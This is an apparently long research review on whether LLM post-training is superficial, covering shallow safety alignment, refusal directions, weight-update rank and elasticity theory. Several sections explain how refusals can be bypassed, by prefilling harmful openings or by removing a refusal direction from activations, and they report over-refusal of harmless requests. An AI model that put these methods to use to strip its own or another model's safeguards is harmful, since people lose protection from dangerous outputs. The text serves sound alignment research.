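| Base model | Question in a plain template | With the three-example prompt | Official post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 (1.57) | 4.33 (4.29) | 4.47 (5.00) |
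| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 (4.92) | 4.44 (4.75) |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 (1.50) | 4.74 (4.96) | 4.67 (5.00) |

Two of the three base models scored higher with the prompt than their post-trained versions. The style of the examples mattered a great deal, as plainly written ones brought Llama-2 7B only to 3.18, with a safety score of 1.97. Lin and colleagues still recommend training for tasks such as programming, mathematics and work as an agent.

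Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, using nine base models and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. Averaged over both turns, every prompted base model scored below its official post-trained version. The gap was small for Llama-2 70B (7.11 against 7.20), which Lin and colleagues had also tested, but large for Llama-3 70B (6.40 against 8.74) and GPT-4 (6.50 against 8.99). The original result therefore seems to depend partly on which models Lin and colleagues chose. Post-training may also have improved between Llama-2 and Llama-3, which would widen the gap even if the base models responded to prompts equally well.

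Prompted models did worst on the second turn, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 and the post-trained GPT-4 scored 9.03. All three examples in the prompt were single exchanges. Extending them to two turns raised Llama-3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the official version's 7.73. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same examples. With good examples, the two did about equally well on the first turn, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second.

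Zhao and colleagues also found that much of the prompt's success came from a setting that Lin and colleagues had barely discussed, which made the base models always take the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With this setting, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first turns with no examples, compared with 7.00 with the prompt. The base model's scores fell when it sampled more randomly, while those of the fine-tuned version hardly moved. Token ranks don't show this difference. The base model's first choice is often what an assistant would write, and post-training makes the model choose it reliably.

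### Refusals and the first few words

Refusals, the part of post-training that matters most for safety, tend to begin with the same few words. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B's chat version began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired each request with a harmful answer and measured the KL divergence between the post-trained and base models at each position of that answer. For both Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. They call this shallow alignment.

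Most of the divergence between a base model and its post-trained version could fall in the first few tokens of a response. Suppose a 100-token response has 2 nats of divergence at each of the first 5 tokens and 0.01 at each of the other 95. The first 5 tokens contribute 10 nats and the rest 0.95, so the first 5 account for 91% of the total.

Real models are probably less extreme. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 nats per token at early positions and 0.5 at late ones for Llama-3.1 8B on harmful requests. If the first 5 of 100 tokens had 1.8 nats each and the rest had 0.5, the first 5 would hold only 16% of the total, so most of the change would come later.

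Some of that later change may be unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that are more likely under the base model than under the post-trained one, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. A model can diverge from its base by half a nat per token because it uses more numbered lists, and still give a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues also tested how base models continue a reply that begins with a few words of refusal. Without these words, the Llama-2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 14.4% when the reply began with "I apologize" and to 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the longer opening, the Gemma 7B base model's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models learn in pretraining that text usually continues as it began, whether by declining or complying, so safety training has little effect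 on responses that don't start with a refusal.

In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' terms, then, making a base model refuse harmful requests takes very little information, perhaps half a dozen words. But a model that opens every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" also refuses harmless requests, such as how to boil an egg. Post-training has to teach the model when to begin that way, and Qi and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure how hard that is.

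### Why training concentrates on the opening

Part of the explanation is that the training data lacks responses that begin harmfully and then refuse. Qi and colleagues point out that in supervised fine-tuning, people write responses that refuse from the first word, since it would be odd to write two steps of a harmful answer and then decline. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so there are almost no harmful continuations for the training to penalize.

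This explains why post-trained models behave like base models inside a harmful answer, but not why training on a complete 300-token refusal should mainly affect its opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how models learn. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual training loss at that position is −log q, which pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − q. At the start of a reply, the base model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, so the push is 0.98. A few words later, after "I'm sorry, but I can't help", it might give the correct next token 0.95, so the push is only 0.05 and the model has little left to learn there.

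Lyu and colleagues call this tendency to continue in the same way *autoregressive consistency*. Formally, for any small ε there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every next token of the response a probability above 1 − ε. From this they prove that gradient descent leaves the probabilities at late positions close to those of the base model. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

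Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for ordinary prose. In the base models of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, they found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled around 0.5. The remaining push is therefore about 0.5, weaker than at the start but far from zero. The theorem also applies only when the total change in the weights is limited, so it doesn't cover long or aggressive training. A looser version of the account, which predicts only that late positions change less than early ones, fits the 0.5 nats that Bach and colleagues measured better than the 0.01 in the illustration.

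Bach and colleagues have a different explanation, which they call incomplete learning. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so the weights that shape those tokens receive a training signal from many positions. A late token contributes only its own term to the loss, and its signal passes through a longer context. On this account, safety training starts to change the model's preferences throughout the response but completes the change only near the beginning.

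To test whether the leftover preferences matter, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favored while the post-trained model was generating text, which in effect exaggerates the changes post-training made. In replies that had already started to comply, the harmful-compliance rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general benchmarks moved by no more than a point or two. Pushing the model further from its base at later positions therefore makes it safer, but it is less clear that weak gradients caused the problem, because some tokens will be more probable under the base model whenever the two models differ.

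Responses whose surprising part comes late can help distinguish the two explanations. If predictability is the cause, training should work well on that part, because the model gives the correct token a low probability. If position is the cause, the training signal should be weak there anyway. A few hundred examples are enough to teach a model to refuse late in a response, which favors predictability.

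The KL penalty in reinforcement learning probably adds to the concentration. Suppose a base model refuses harmful requests 30% of the time, and developers want 99%. The trained model must then diverge from the base model by at least 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.3) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.7), or about 1.14 nats. If the first word determines whether the reply is a refusal, changing only that word's probabilities can achieve this minimum. Rewording the rest of the refusal would increase the penalty without increasing the reward.

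But if the penalty were the only constraint, training would still change the later positions. If a base model recovers from a harmful beginning once in 1,000 times, the ideal post-trained model would recover about 13% of the time, according to the formula Li and Liu use for the best trade-off between reward and divergence (with a reward of 1 for a refusal and β = 0.2). Actual training falls short of this because the model rarely generates the harmful beginnings from which it could learn to recover.

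### Training that reaches further into a response

If the pattern comes from the training data, different data should change it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 7B on 256 harmful requests, training it to refuse immediately in half of the cases and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer in the other half. They mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its usual behavior. The fine-tuned model diverged more from the base model at later token positions. When replies already began with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the harmful-compliance rate fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model lost about two points on a test of general helpfulness.

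This makes it hard to regard shallow alignment as a fixed property of language models. But the protection has limits. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma-2 9B with this kind of training on replies that already contained 500 harmful tokens. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The ordinary version almost never refused, so the training helped, but much less than it had near the start of a reply.

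Lyu and colleagues found that the training also protects less well when a reply goes wrong partway through than when it goes wrong at the beginning. They argue that depth is therefore an incomplete goal, and that models should learn to recover from any point in a response. A model they trained to do this complied with harmful requests 3% to 6% of the time after going wrong partway, compared with 18% to 34% for a model trained to recover only from bad beginnings.

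Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so Qi and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for changing the probabilities of a response's first five tokens. After they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B's chat version to summarize conversations, it complied with 23.4% of harmful requests without the penalty and 3.2% with it. The summaries were almost equally good. This is some of the best evidence that this model's refusals depend mostly on the opening tokens, because protecting those tokens preserved the refusals even though the rest of the response was nearly free to change.

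Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, sorted training pairs of safe and unsafe responses from easy to hard, counting a pair as easy if the model's own reply already resembled the safe one. They ran DPO in three stages, each using the model from the previous stage as its reference. To see how far into a response the effect reached, they calculated how much training had lowered the log probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the new method. On three safety benchmarks unlike the training data, the average rate of harmful responses fell from 23.5% to 9.9%.

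In natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less probable, and a reduction of 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less probable. So even standard DPO had a substantial effect well beyond the opening, which would be unexpected if all safety training were shallow. It is also unclear whether the new method made the training deeper. The reduction grew 2.7-fold at positions 20 to 100 and about threefold over the whole response, so training became stronger everywhere by a similar factor. The method lets the model move further from its starting point in total, which may explain most of the increase.

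The researchers in this study used low-rank updates to train models with 8 to 9 billion weights. They started from post-trained models whose refusals had been removed, not from base models, so a capacity to recognize harmful requests may have survived from the earlier training.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found direct signs of such a capacity. They interrupted models at various points in harmful and harmless replies, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and recorded the internal activations at that marker. A simple linear classifier using these activations distinguished harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy. Using it to stop harmful replies worked almost perfectly at every depth they tried, up to 2,500 tokens. In models with strong safety training, inserting the marker alone often made them refuse.

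So the information that a reply is harmful is still present long after the model stops acting on it. The classifier can't show that safety training put it there, since a base model might also represent the difference between a recipe and instructions for a weapon. But it suggests that shallow alignment is more a failure to use information than a lack of it. Researchers who study the refusal direction, along which a model's activations differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers, look for the mechanism that connects this information to the model's behavior.

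Another approach keeps the effect concentrated but moves it to a more useful point in the output. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained models to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewarded the model when its decision matched the known nature of the conversation. The resulting divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply. When they replaced a model's decision with the opposite one, the safety of the reply changed accordingly.

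For Llama-3.1 8B, the average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. Without any training, the instructions to assess and decide raised it to only 66.3%. However, refusals also rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest, which consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Small changes at decisive points

Ma and colleagues' models would still look shallow by a count of tokens, because a short span determines everything that follows. Whether that makes their alignment superficial depends on how "superficial" is defined.

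Reasoning models show most clearly that a change can be small without being superficial. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The next-token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. Yet inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions gradually recovered the gain in accuracy, much as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found when it replaced about 4% of tokens. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered its accuracy to the base level.

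A solution to a hard math problem contains a few points where the choice of approach determines whether it reaches the answer, with a lot of routine algebra in between. Much of being good at mathematics is getting those few choices right. The share of unchanged tokens also depends on the training method. In *Sparse but Critical*, supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, throughout the response, so sparse change isn't a general feature of post-training.

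The first word of a refusal can also decide whether someone receives dangerous help. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that alignment teaches formats and styles, but "I cannot" is a matter of style only if the model was going to withhold the help anyway. Lin and colleagues count "cannot" and "sorry" as stylistic tokens along with "Thank" and "Here", but removing "cannot" may reverse a reply's meaning instead of just making it less polite, as removing "Thank" would.

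The output is also weak evidence of how the model made the choice. One model might refuse any request that contains the word "bomb", while another works out what the user intends to do. On a benchmark of requests for help building bombs, the two could have the same probabilities at every position. They would differ on a question about bath bombs, or on a dangerous request that doesn't use the word. Post-training changed only the opening of a reply in both models, but only the first model's alignment is superficial in a sense that matters for safety.

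A small change, such as the one in the earlier lock-picking refusal, also isn't necessarily easy to undo. That protecting the first five tokens worked suggests Llama-2 7B's refusals were easy to remove because so little had to change. But token comparisons can't show how many parts of a network the choice of those tokens depends on, because they record only what the model would write, not the computation behind it.

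## Studies of internal representations and small weight changes

Researchers examine a model's activations to find out what happens before it writes "I cannot". For each token, a language model maintains a list of a few thousand numbers, and each layer adds to these numbers. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in this space is a particular combination of the numbers, and a point's component along a direction measures how far the point lies in that direction.

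### One direction for refusal

To find a direction for refusal, researchers run a model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, average the activations within each group, and subtract:

refusal direction = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference, (4, 0), points along the first axis. A new request with the activation (4, 7) would have a component of 4 along this direction. The 7, which might reflect the topic, would not affect this component. Removing the component would leave (0, 7).

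A difference between averages is only a correlation, so the direction might track words that harmful requests share and have no effect on the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested whether it causes refusals, using 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the component along the refusal direction from the activations, refusals fell sharply and the models gave harmful answers. When they added the direction during 100 harmless requests, the models refused those requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that the poses could strain the body.

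The models came from several developers and had different kinds of safety training, so this result is unlikely to be specific to one of them. But Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions at different places in each network and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. Their result therefore shows that one direction can control refusal, though others might too.

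### Several directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by directly optimizing a direction's effect on refusals, without taking averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found *cones* with up to five dimensions. A cone consists of all the mixtures of a few perpendicular directions in non-negative amounts. These mixtures also controlled refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions rose.

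Perpendicular directions don't necessarily belong to separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction often weakened the component along another in later layers. They then found several directions that do not affect each other this way. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these at once stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the difference-of-averages direction did.

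The difference of averages also captures things other than refusal. Removing this direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing the optimized direction lowered the score only to 56.7.

Larger Qwen 2.5 models seemed to support cones with more dimensions. This may be because they use more numbers to represent each token: 5,120 in the 14-billion-weight model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-weight model. The extra dimensions might make refusals in larger models harder to remove, but the comparison covers only one model family and involves no further training.

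In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) replicated the experiment and found a weaker effect than the original. Removing one direction from Llama-3.1 8B's activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Maskey and colleagues still conclude that a single universal direction controls these refusals, but the remaining refusals could equally depend on the additional directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. The choice of direction may also matter. Arditi and colleagues chose theirs by its effect on replies, while Maskey and colleagues chose theirs by how well it separated refused requests from harmless ones. A direction can separate two groups well without having much effect on what the model does.

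Mistaken refusals were less uniform. For example, the model might decline to classify the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", although doing so would harm nobody. The directions for such errors differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Their average overlapped only partially with the direction for harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 (1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles).

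Models also decline requests for reasons largely unrelated to safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, questions with missing information, and requests that treat the model as a person with a body. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

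Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals in most safety categories, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities, or that treated them as human. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations into smaller features, and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, plus features specific to particular categories. This helps reconcile the results, because adding any refusal direction can trigger the shared core and make refusal look simpler than it is.

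### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model might internally represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) looked for separate signals of harmfulness and refusal at two points in the prompt. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. Activations at the last token before the reply, after the markers that close the user's turn, grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

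Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers gave the model a harmless request and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model refuse without changing its assessment of whether the request is harmful.

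The harmfulness signal also survived fine-tuning that trained models to accept harmful requests. This suggests that the fine-tuned models still recognize harm, but that recognizing it no longer leads them to refuse. *HARC* (2026) tries to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal by training models so that the two directions work together, and reports that this makes them safer without reducing their general abilities.

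These experiments used post-trained models, so they cannot show when the harmfulness signal formed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied a related question in OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The study compared activations on moral and neutral texts and found three directions that together form a "moral subspace". After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its final pretrained form, rising to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later post-training did not rotate it further.

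The refusal direction, by contrast, came mostly from post-training. Its cosine similarity with the nearest equivalent in the base model was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. That is still more than chance would give, since 95% of comparable random directions stayed below 0.07. The general rotation during fine-tuning may explain part of the difference, but it was only 40 degrees.

In OLMo-3, pretraining supplied the moral distinctions, but post-training added most of the mechanism for refusing. This complicates the idea that post-training selects from what a base model already has. The addition may still be small. To judge its size, researchers have looked at how much of a network must change to alter its behavior.

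### A few units, or only the last layer

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose a safety-specific version of the original hypothesis. They start with a model that can and does fulfill malicious requests. They argue that safety training teaches it to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. They call this choice the "reasoning direction", which is not a direction in activation space. Since the task is close to a yes-or-no classification, they expect a small part of the network to be enough to perform it.

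Li and Kim removed units (mostly individual neurons and input channels) and measured which removals hurt safety and which hurt general usefulness. Only 1.3% to 1.4% of units mattered for safety alone. Others mattered for both, and at least 20% seemed to matter for neither. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to repurpose the safety units for the new task, which would explain why it weakens refusals. When they froze 7.5% of the units during fine-tuning, the model kept most of its safety.

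The 7.5% includes the most important of the units that serve both purposes, so protecting safety took about five times as many units as serve safety alone. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) similarly found that the neurons responsible for safety are sparse but overlap heavily with those responsible for helpfulness. Even a small percentage can be a large number of weights. If all units were the same size, 1.3% of a model with 7 billion weights would be about 90 million.

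Li and Kim think safety alignment need not be superficial. They suggest that safety training should teach a model to reconsider its choice at every token. If this solved the problem of adversarial prompts, they say, the term "superficial" might no longer apply.

Another approach is to fix in advance which part of the network may change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin et al., 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changes to its output layer alone, which converts the final activations into a score for each possible next token. Changing this layer can make some words more likely but cannot change how the network processes the text. The researchers froze the rest of the network in Llama-2 base models and trained the output layer to imitate the next-token probabilities of the official chat versions.

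| Model and test | Base model | With new output layer | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, harmful requests answered (%) | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 13B, harmful requests answered (%) | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B, truthful and informative answers (%) | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| 13B, truthful and informative answers (%) | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| 7B, grade-school math solved (%) | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| 13B, grade-school math solved (%) | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |

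The new output layer brought all of the gain in safety and a little over half of the gain in mathematics. The model with the new layer had learned to write out a calculation but still could not do the sum reliably. In one of the remaining errors, when asked for the total cost of some pastries, it set out the same steps as the chat version but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

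An output layer can only use information that the frozen layers already provide, so the base models' final activations must have distinguished harmful requests from math problems. This is good evidence that some recognition of harm comes from pretraining. The distinction may have been coarse, though. This safety test contained only harmful requests, so it didn't penalize models for refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

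Chen and colleagues also attached a trained output layer to models that had lost their safety training, and recovered 88% of the effect without lowering scores on a test of general knowledge. Base models that they fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples answered 84% and 82% of harmful requests, so learning an assistant's style evidently doesn't teach a model to refuse them.

Calling all of this superficial assumes that the last layer is the shallow part of a network. The output layer of Llama-2 7B contains about 131 million weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition counts bits regardless of where in the network they go, so a change to that layer is not automatically small.

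### The rank of an update

If post-training changes a model only slightly, the changes in its weights might reflect this. Researchers often describe an update by its rank, the number of independent directions it uses. Under this strict definition, ordinary fine-tuning nearly always produces a full-rank update, because every direction changes at least slightly. Researchers therefore use less strict measures, which can give very different results.

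Suppose an update has 100 directions, one with a strength of 10 and 99 with a strength of 1. Counting every direction with at least 1% of the greatest strength gives 100, so the update looks spread out. *Stable rank*, which divides the sum of the squared strengths by the square of the greatest, gives (100 + 99)/100, or about 2, so the same update looks highly concentrated.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found this disagreement in real models. After supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the count was 97.3% of its maximum, close to the 99.6% for random noise, but stable rank was 9.7% of its maximum, compared with 43.6% for noise. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones. The updates in thirteen pairs of released models, with up to 8 billion weights, had the same general shape.

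Fine-tuning tends to concentrate the weight update in a few strong directions whatever the data teaches, so those directions are not by themselves a sign of superficial alignment. Altaf fine-tuned the same base model on other kinds of text and found that stable rank was 9.3% of the maximum for Wikipedia articles and 9.4% for computer code, almost the same as for instructions. Wikipedia text with its words in random order gave the most concentrated update, at 4.2%. Preference training gave 5.3% with real preferences and 5.5% after Altaf swapped the better and worse responses in half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn.

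An earlier study by Wu and colleagues measured the rank of the whole weight matrices before and after post-training, found almost no difference, and concluded that post-training is superficial. Altaf tested this inference by adding random noise of the same size as the real post-training update to Qwen3-0.6B's base weights. The rank measure changed by only 0.5%, but the model's score on grade-school math fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. Real post-training changed the measure by 0.13% and produced a working assistant. So the measure barely changes after an update of this size, whether the update improves the model or ruins it. Altaf notes that this doesn't show that post-training is deep either.

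In OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8% of their overall size, while preference training and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than 0.5%. Most of this change therefore came from imitating example responses. But the experiment with random noise shows that two updates of equal size can have opposite results, so the size of an update is a poor predictor of its effect.

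Counts of unchanged weights need similarly careful interpretation. In the same OLMo model, 39% of weights were identical before and after preference training, and 52% before and after reinforcement learning. An update may look sparse partly because developers usually store weights in a format with limited precision, which rounds small changes away. In Altaf's own first runs, 77% to 98% of weights appeared not to change for this reason.

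### Different training, different mechanisms

Most of these studies examine finished chat models, so they can't separate the effects of post-training in general from those of a particular method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on responses that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate on adversarial prompts, with the refusal rate on harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in parentheses.

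| Model | Base (%) | Supervised (%) | With reasoning (%) | ORPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.5 (6.0) | 47.8 (59.6) | 45.3 (42.8) | 21.8 (34.4) |
| Gemma-2 9B | 59.1 (0.4) | 44.2 (36.0) | 38.6 (0.8) | 3.4 (31.6) |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 (17.2) | 35.3 (62.4) | 36.6 (24.0) | 18.8 (32.0) |

In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle to later layers after the first two methods, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

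Nguyen and colleagues then measured how much individual components contribute to refusal by swapping activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama, one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, played an important role after ordinary fine-tuning. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from a single feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many feed-forward blocks. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks had the largest effects after every training method.

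So post-training does not always produce the same refusal mechanism, and the training method has some influence on how concentrated the mechanism is. The details are less certain, because the ranking of Gemma's components after ORPO was unstable when the researchers resampled their prompts, and 7% of harmless prompts changed between refusal and compliance when they ran the same Gemma model twice. ORPO also used 11,179 training prompts while the other methods used 20,000, so the data may account for some of the differences.

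Refusal was also harder to separate from other abilities in some models than in others, so the clean separation in the original experiments doesn't hold for every model. Adding the refusal direction to Gemma's activations hardly affected its score on a general knowledge test. In the Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning, the score fell from 35.5% to zero as the researchers added the direction more strongly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had shown little knowledge on this test to begin with, but a score of zero means that it had stopped giving usable answers.

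### Low-dimensional does not mean superficial

Even where a single direction controls refusal, alignment isn't necessarily superficial. Refusing is close to a yes-or-no decision, so a network, however complex its computation, must at some point reduce the result to something that tips the reply toward refusing or complying. A model that reacts to the word "bomb" and one that works out the user's intent could each have a single refusal direction, and removing it would stop the refusals in both.

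Such directions are also common. Arditi and colleagues cite work that found them for truth, humor, sentiment, language and topic. A direction for sentiment doesn't show that a model's grasp of sentiment is shallow, or that post-training put it there. As with the rank of an update, the finding about refusal needs a comparison. It would be evidence of superficiality if refusal used fewer dimensions than yes-or-no distinctions that models learn in pretraining.

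A better test examines the information that feeds into the decision. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3 and copied increasingly large parts of the moral subspace from one request's activations to the other's. Copying more of the subspace changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusal leveled off at about what a single harm direction achieved. Roughly three-quarters of the information that determined refusal lay outside the moral subspace. So this model can make moral distinctions that have little influence on what it refuses.

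That is a more direct argument for superficiality than a count of directions, but the full test covers only one model. In a smaller check on Llama-3.1 8B, refusals did depend on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the written reasoning could change the decision in either direction. A narrow basis for refusal also may not be a fault, since developers presumably want a model to refuse to give instructions for making a weapon because they are dangerous, regardless of what it has learned about loyalty or fairness.

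Post-training also teaches an assistant to follow instructions, admit uncertainty, ask for missing information and reason through problems. Conclusions about refusing dangerous requests don't necessarily extend to these behaviors. Chen and colleagues could not confine all of the improvement in mathematics to the output layer, and Joad and colleagues found that some refusals of incomplete questions remained after they removed the safety direction.

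A single point of control makes post-training easier to undo for someone who can edit a model's internals. They need to disable only that last step, however sophisticated the computation before it. Further training may not make the same change, because it adjusts all the trainable weights in whatever way reduces the error on its data.

The model that remains after such an edit isn't a base model either. With the refusal direction removed, the chat version of Llama-3 8B wrote a defamatory article with a headline when asked for one. In OLMo-3, removing the direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but changed the moral judgment score by only two points. These models lost one trained behavior and kept most of the others, so their lost refusals are not evidence of reversion.

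## Mathematical theories of reversion and the experiments that test them

Removing the refusal direction leaves an assistant that no longer refuses, but further training might return the model to its pretraining distribution. Several teams have tried to derive mathematically whether it should. In the best-known theory, elasticity, Ji and colleagues argue that a model retains its pretraining distribution because pretraining used far more data than post-training. Their paper won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A rival theory from 2026 explains the same loss of behavior without any pull toward pretraining.

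### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because probable tokens take fewer bits to store. Ji and colleagues use this to measure pretraining and post-training on the same scale. The better a model has learned a dataset, the fewer bits it needs to encode that dataset.

To make the problem tractable, the theory simplifies language to a tree. Every token is a 0 or a 1, every response is a path from the root, and each branch has a weight that reflects how often responses take it. A model with a finite number of parameters cannot store the whole tree, so the theory cuts it off at a depth d, which grows with the size of the model. The model gives short codes to common paths and long codes to rare ones, and it encodes responses longer than d tokens in pieces of d tokens.

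Suppose d is 2, and the four possible paths have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best codes for them are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, for an average of 1.75 bits. Without the probabilities, each path would need 2 bits.

The theory's main quantity is the *normalized compression rate*, the average code length minus log M, where M is the number of paths in the cut tree. In the example it is 1.75 − 2, or −0.25 bits. The paper's formula and its description in words seem to conflict on whether a high or a low rate is good. The proof uses the formula, in which a lower rate means better prediction and a rate of zero means prediction no better than a blind guess.

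### The elasticity theorem

The theorem concerns three datasets: the pretraining corpus D₁, the post-training data D₂, and the data for some further fine-tuning, D₃. It assumes that k = |D₁|/|D₂| is very large and that l = |D₃|/|D₂| is small. Writing γ₁ and γ₂ for the normalized compression rates of the pretraining and post-training data, Ji and colleagues state that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(−k × dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl < 0 and dγ₂/dl > 0

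The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the amount of new data grows, the model should therefore predict the pretraining data slightly better and the post-training data worse, and the decline should be about k times as large as the improvement.

A model trained on 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 200 million tokens of post-training data has k = 10,000. If further fine-tuning lengthens the code for the post-training data by 0.1 nats per token, then by the theorem the code for the pretraining data gets shorter by about 0.00001 nats per token. A user might well notice the change in the assistant's behavior, but the improvement on web pages would be too small to notice.

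There is a simpler way to see where the factor k comes from. If a model already fits the combined data as well as it can, no tiny change to the model can shorten the total code. Any saving on one dataset must therefore cost the same amount on the other:

|D₁| × Δγ₁ + |D₂| × Δγ₂ = 0

Dividing by |D₂| gives Δγ₂ = −k × Δγ₁. In the example, 0.1 nats on each of 200 million tokens and 0.00001 nats on each of 2 trillion tokens both come to 20 million nats.

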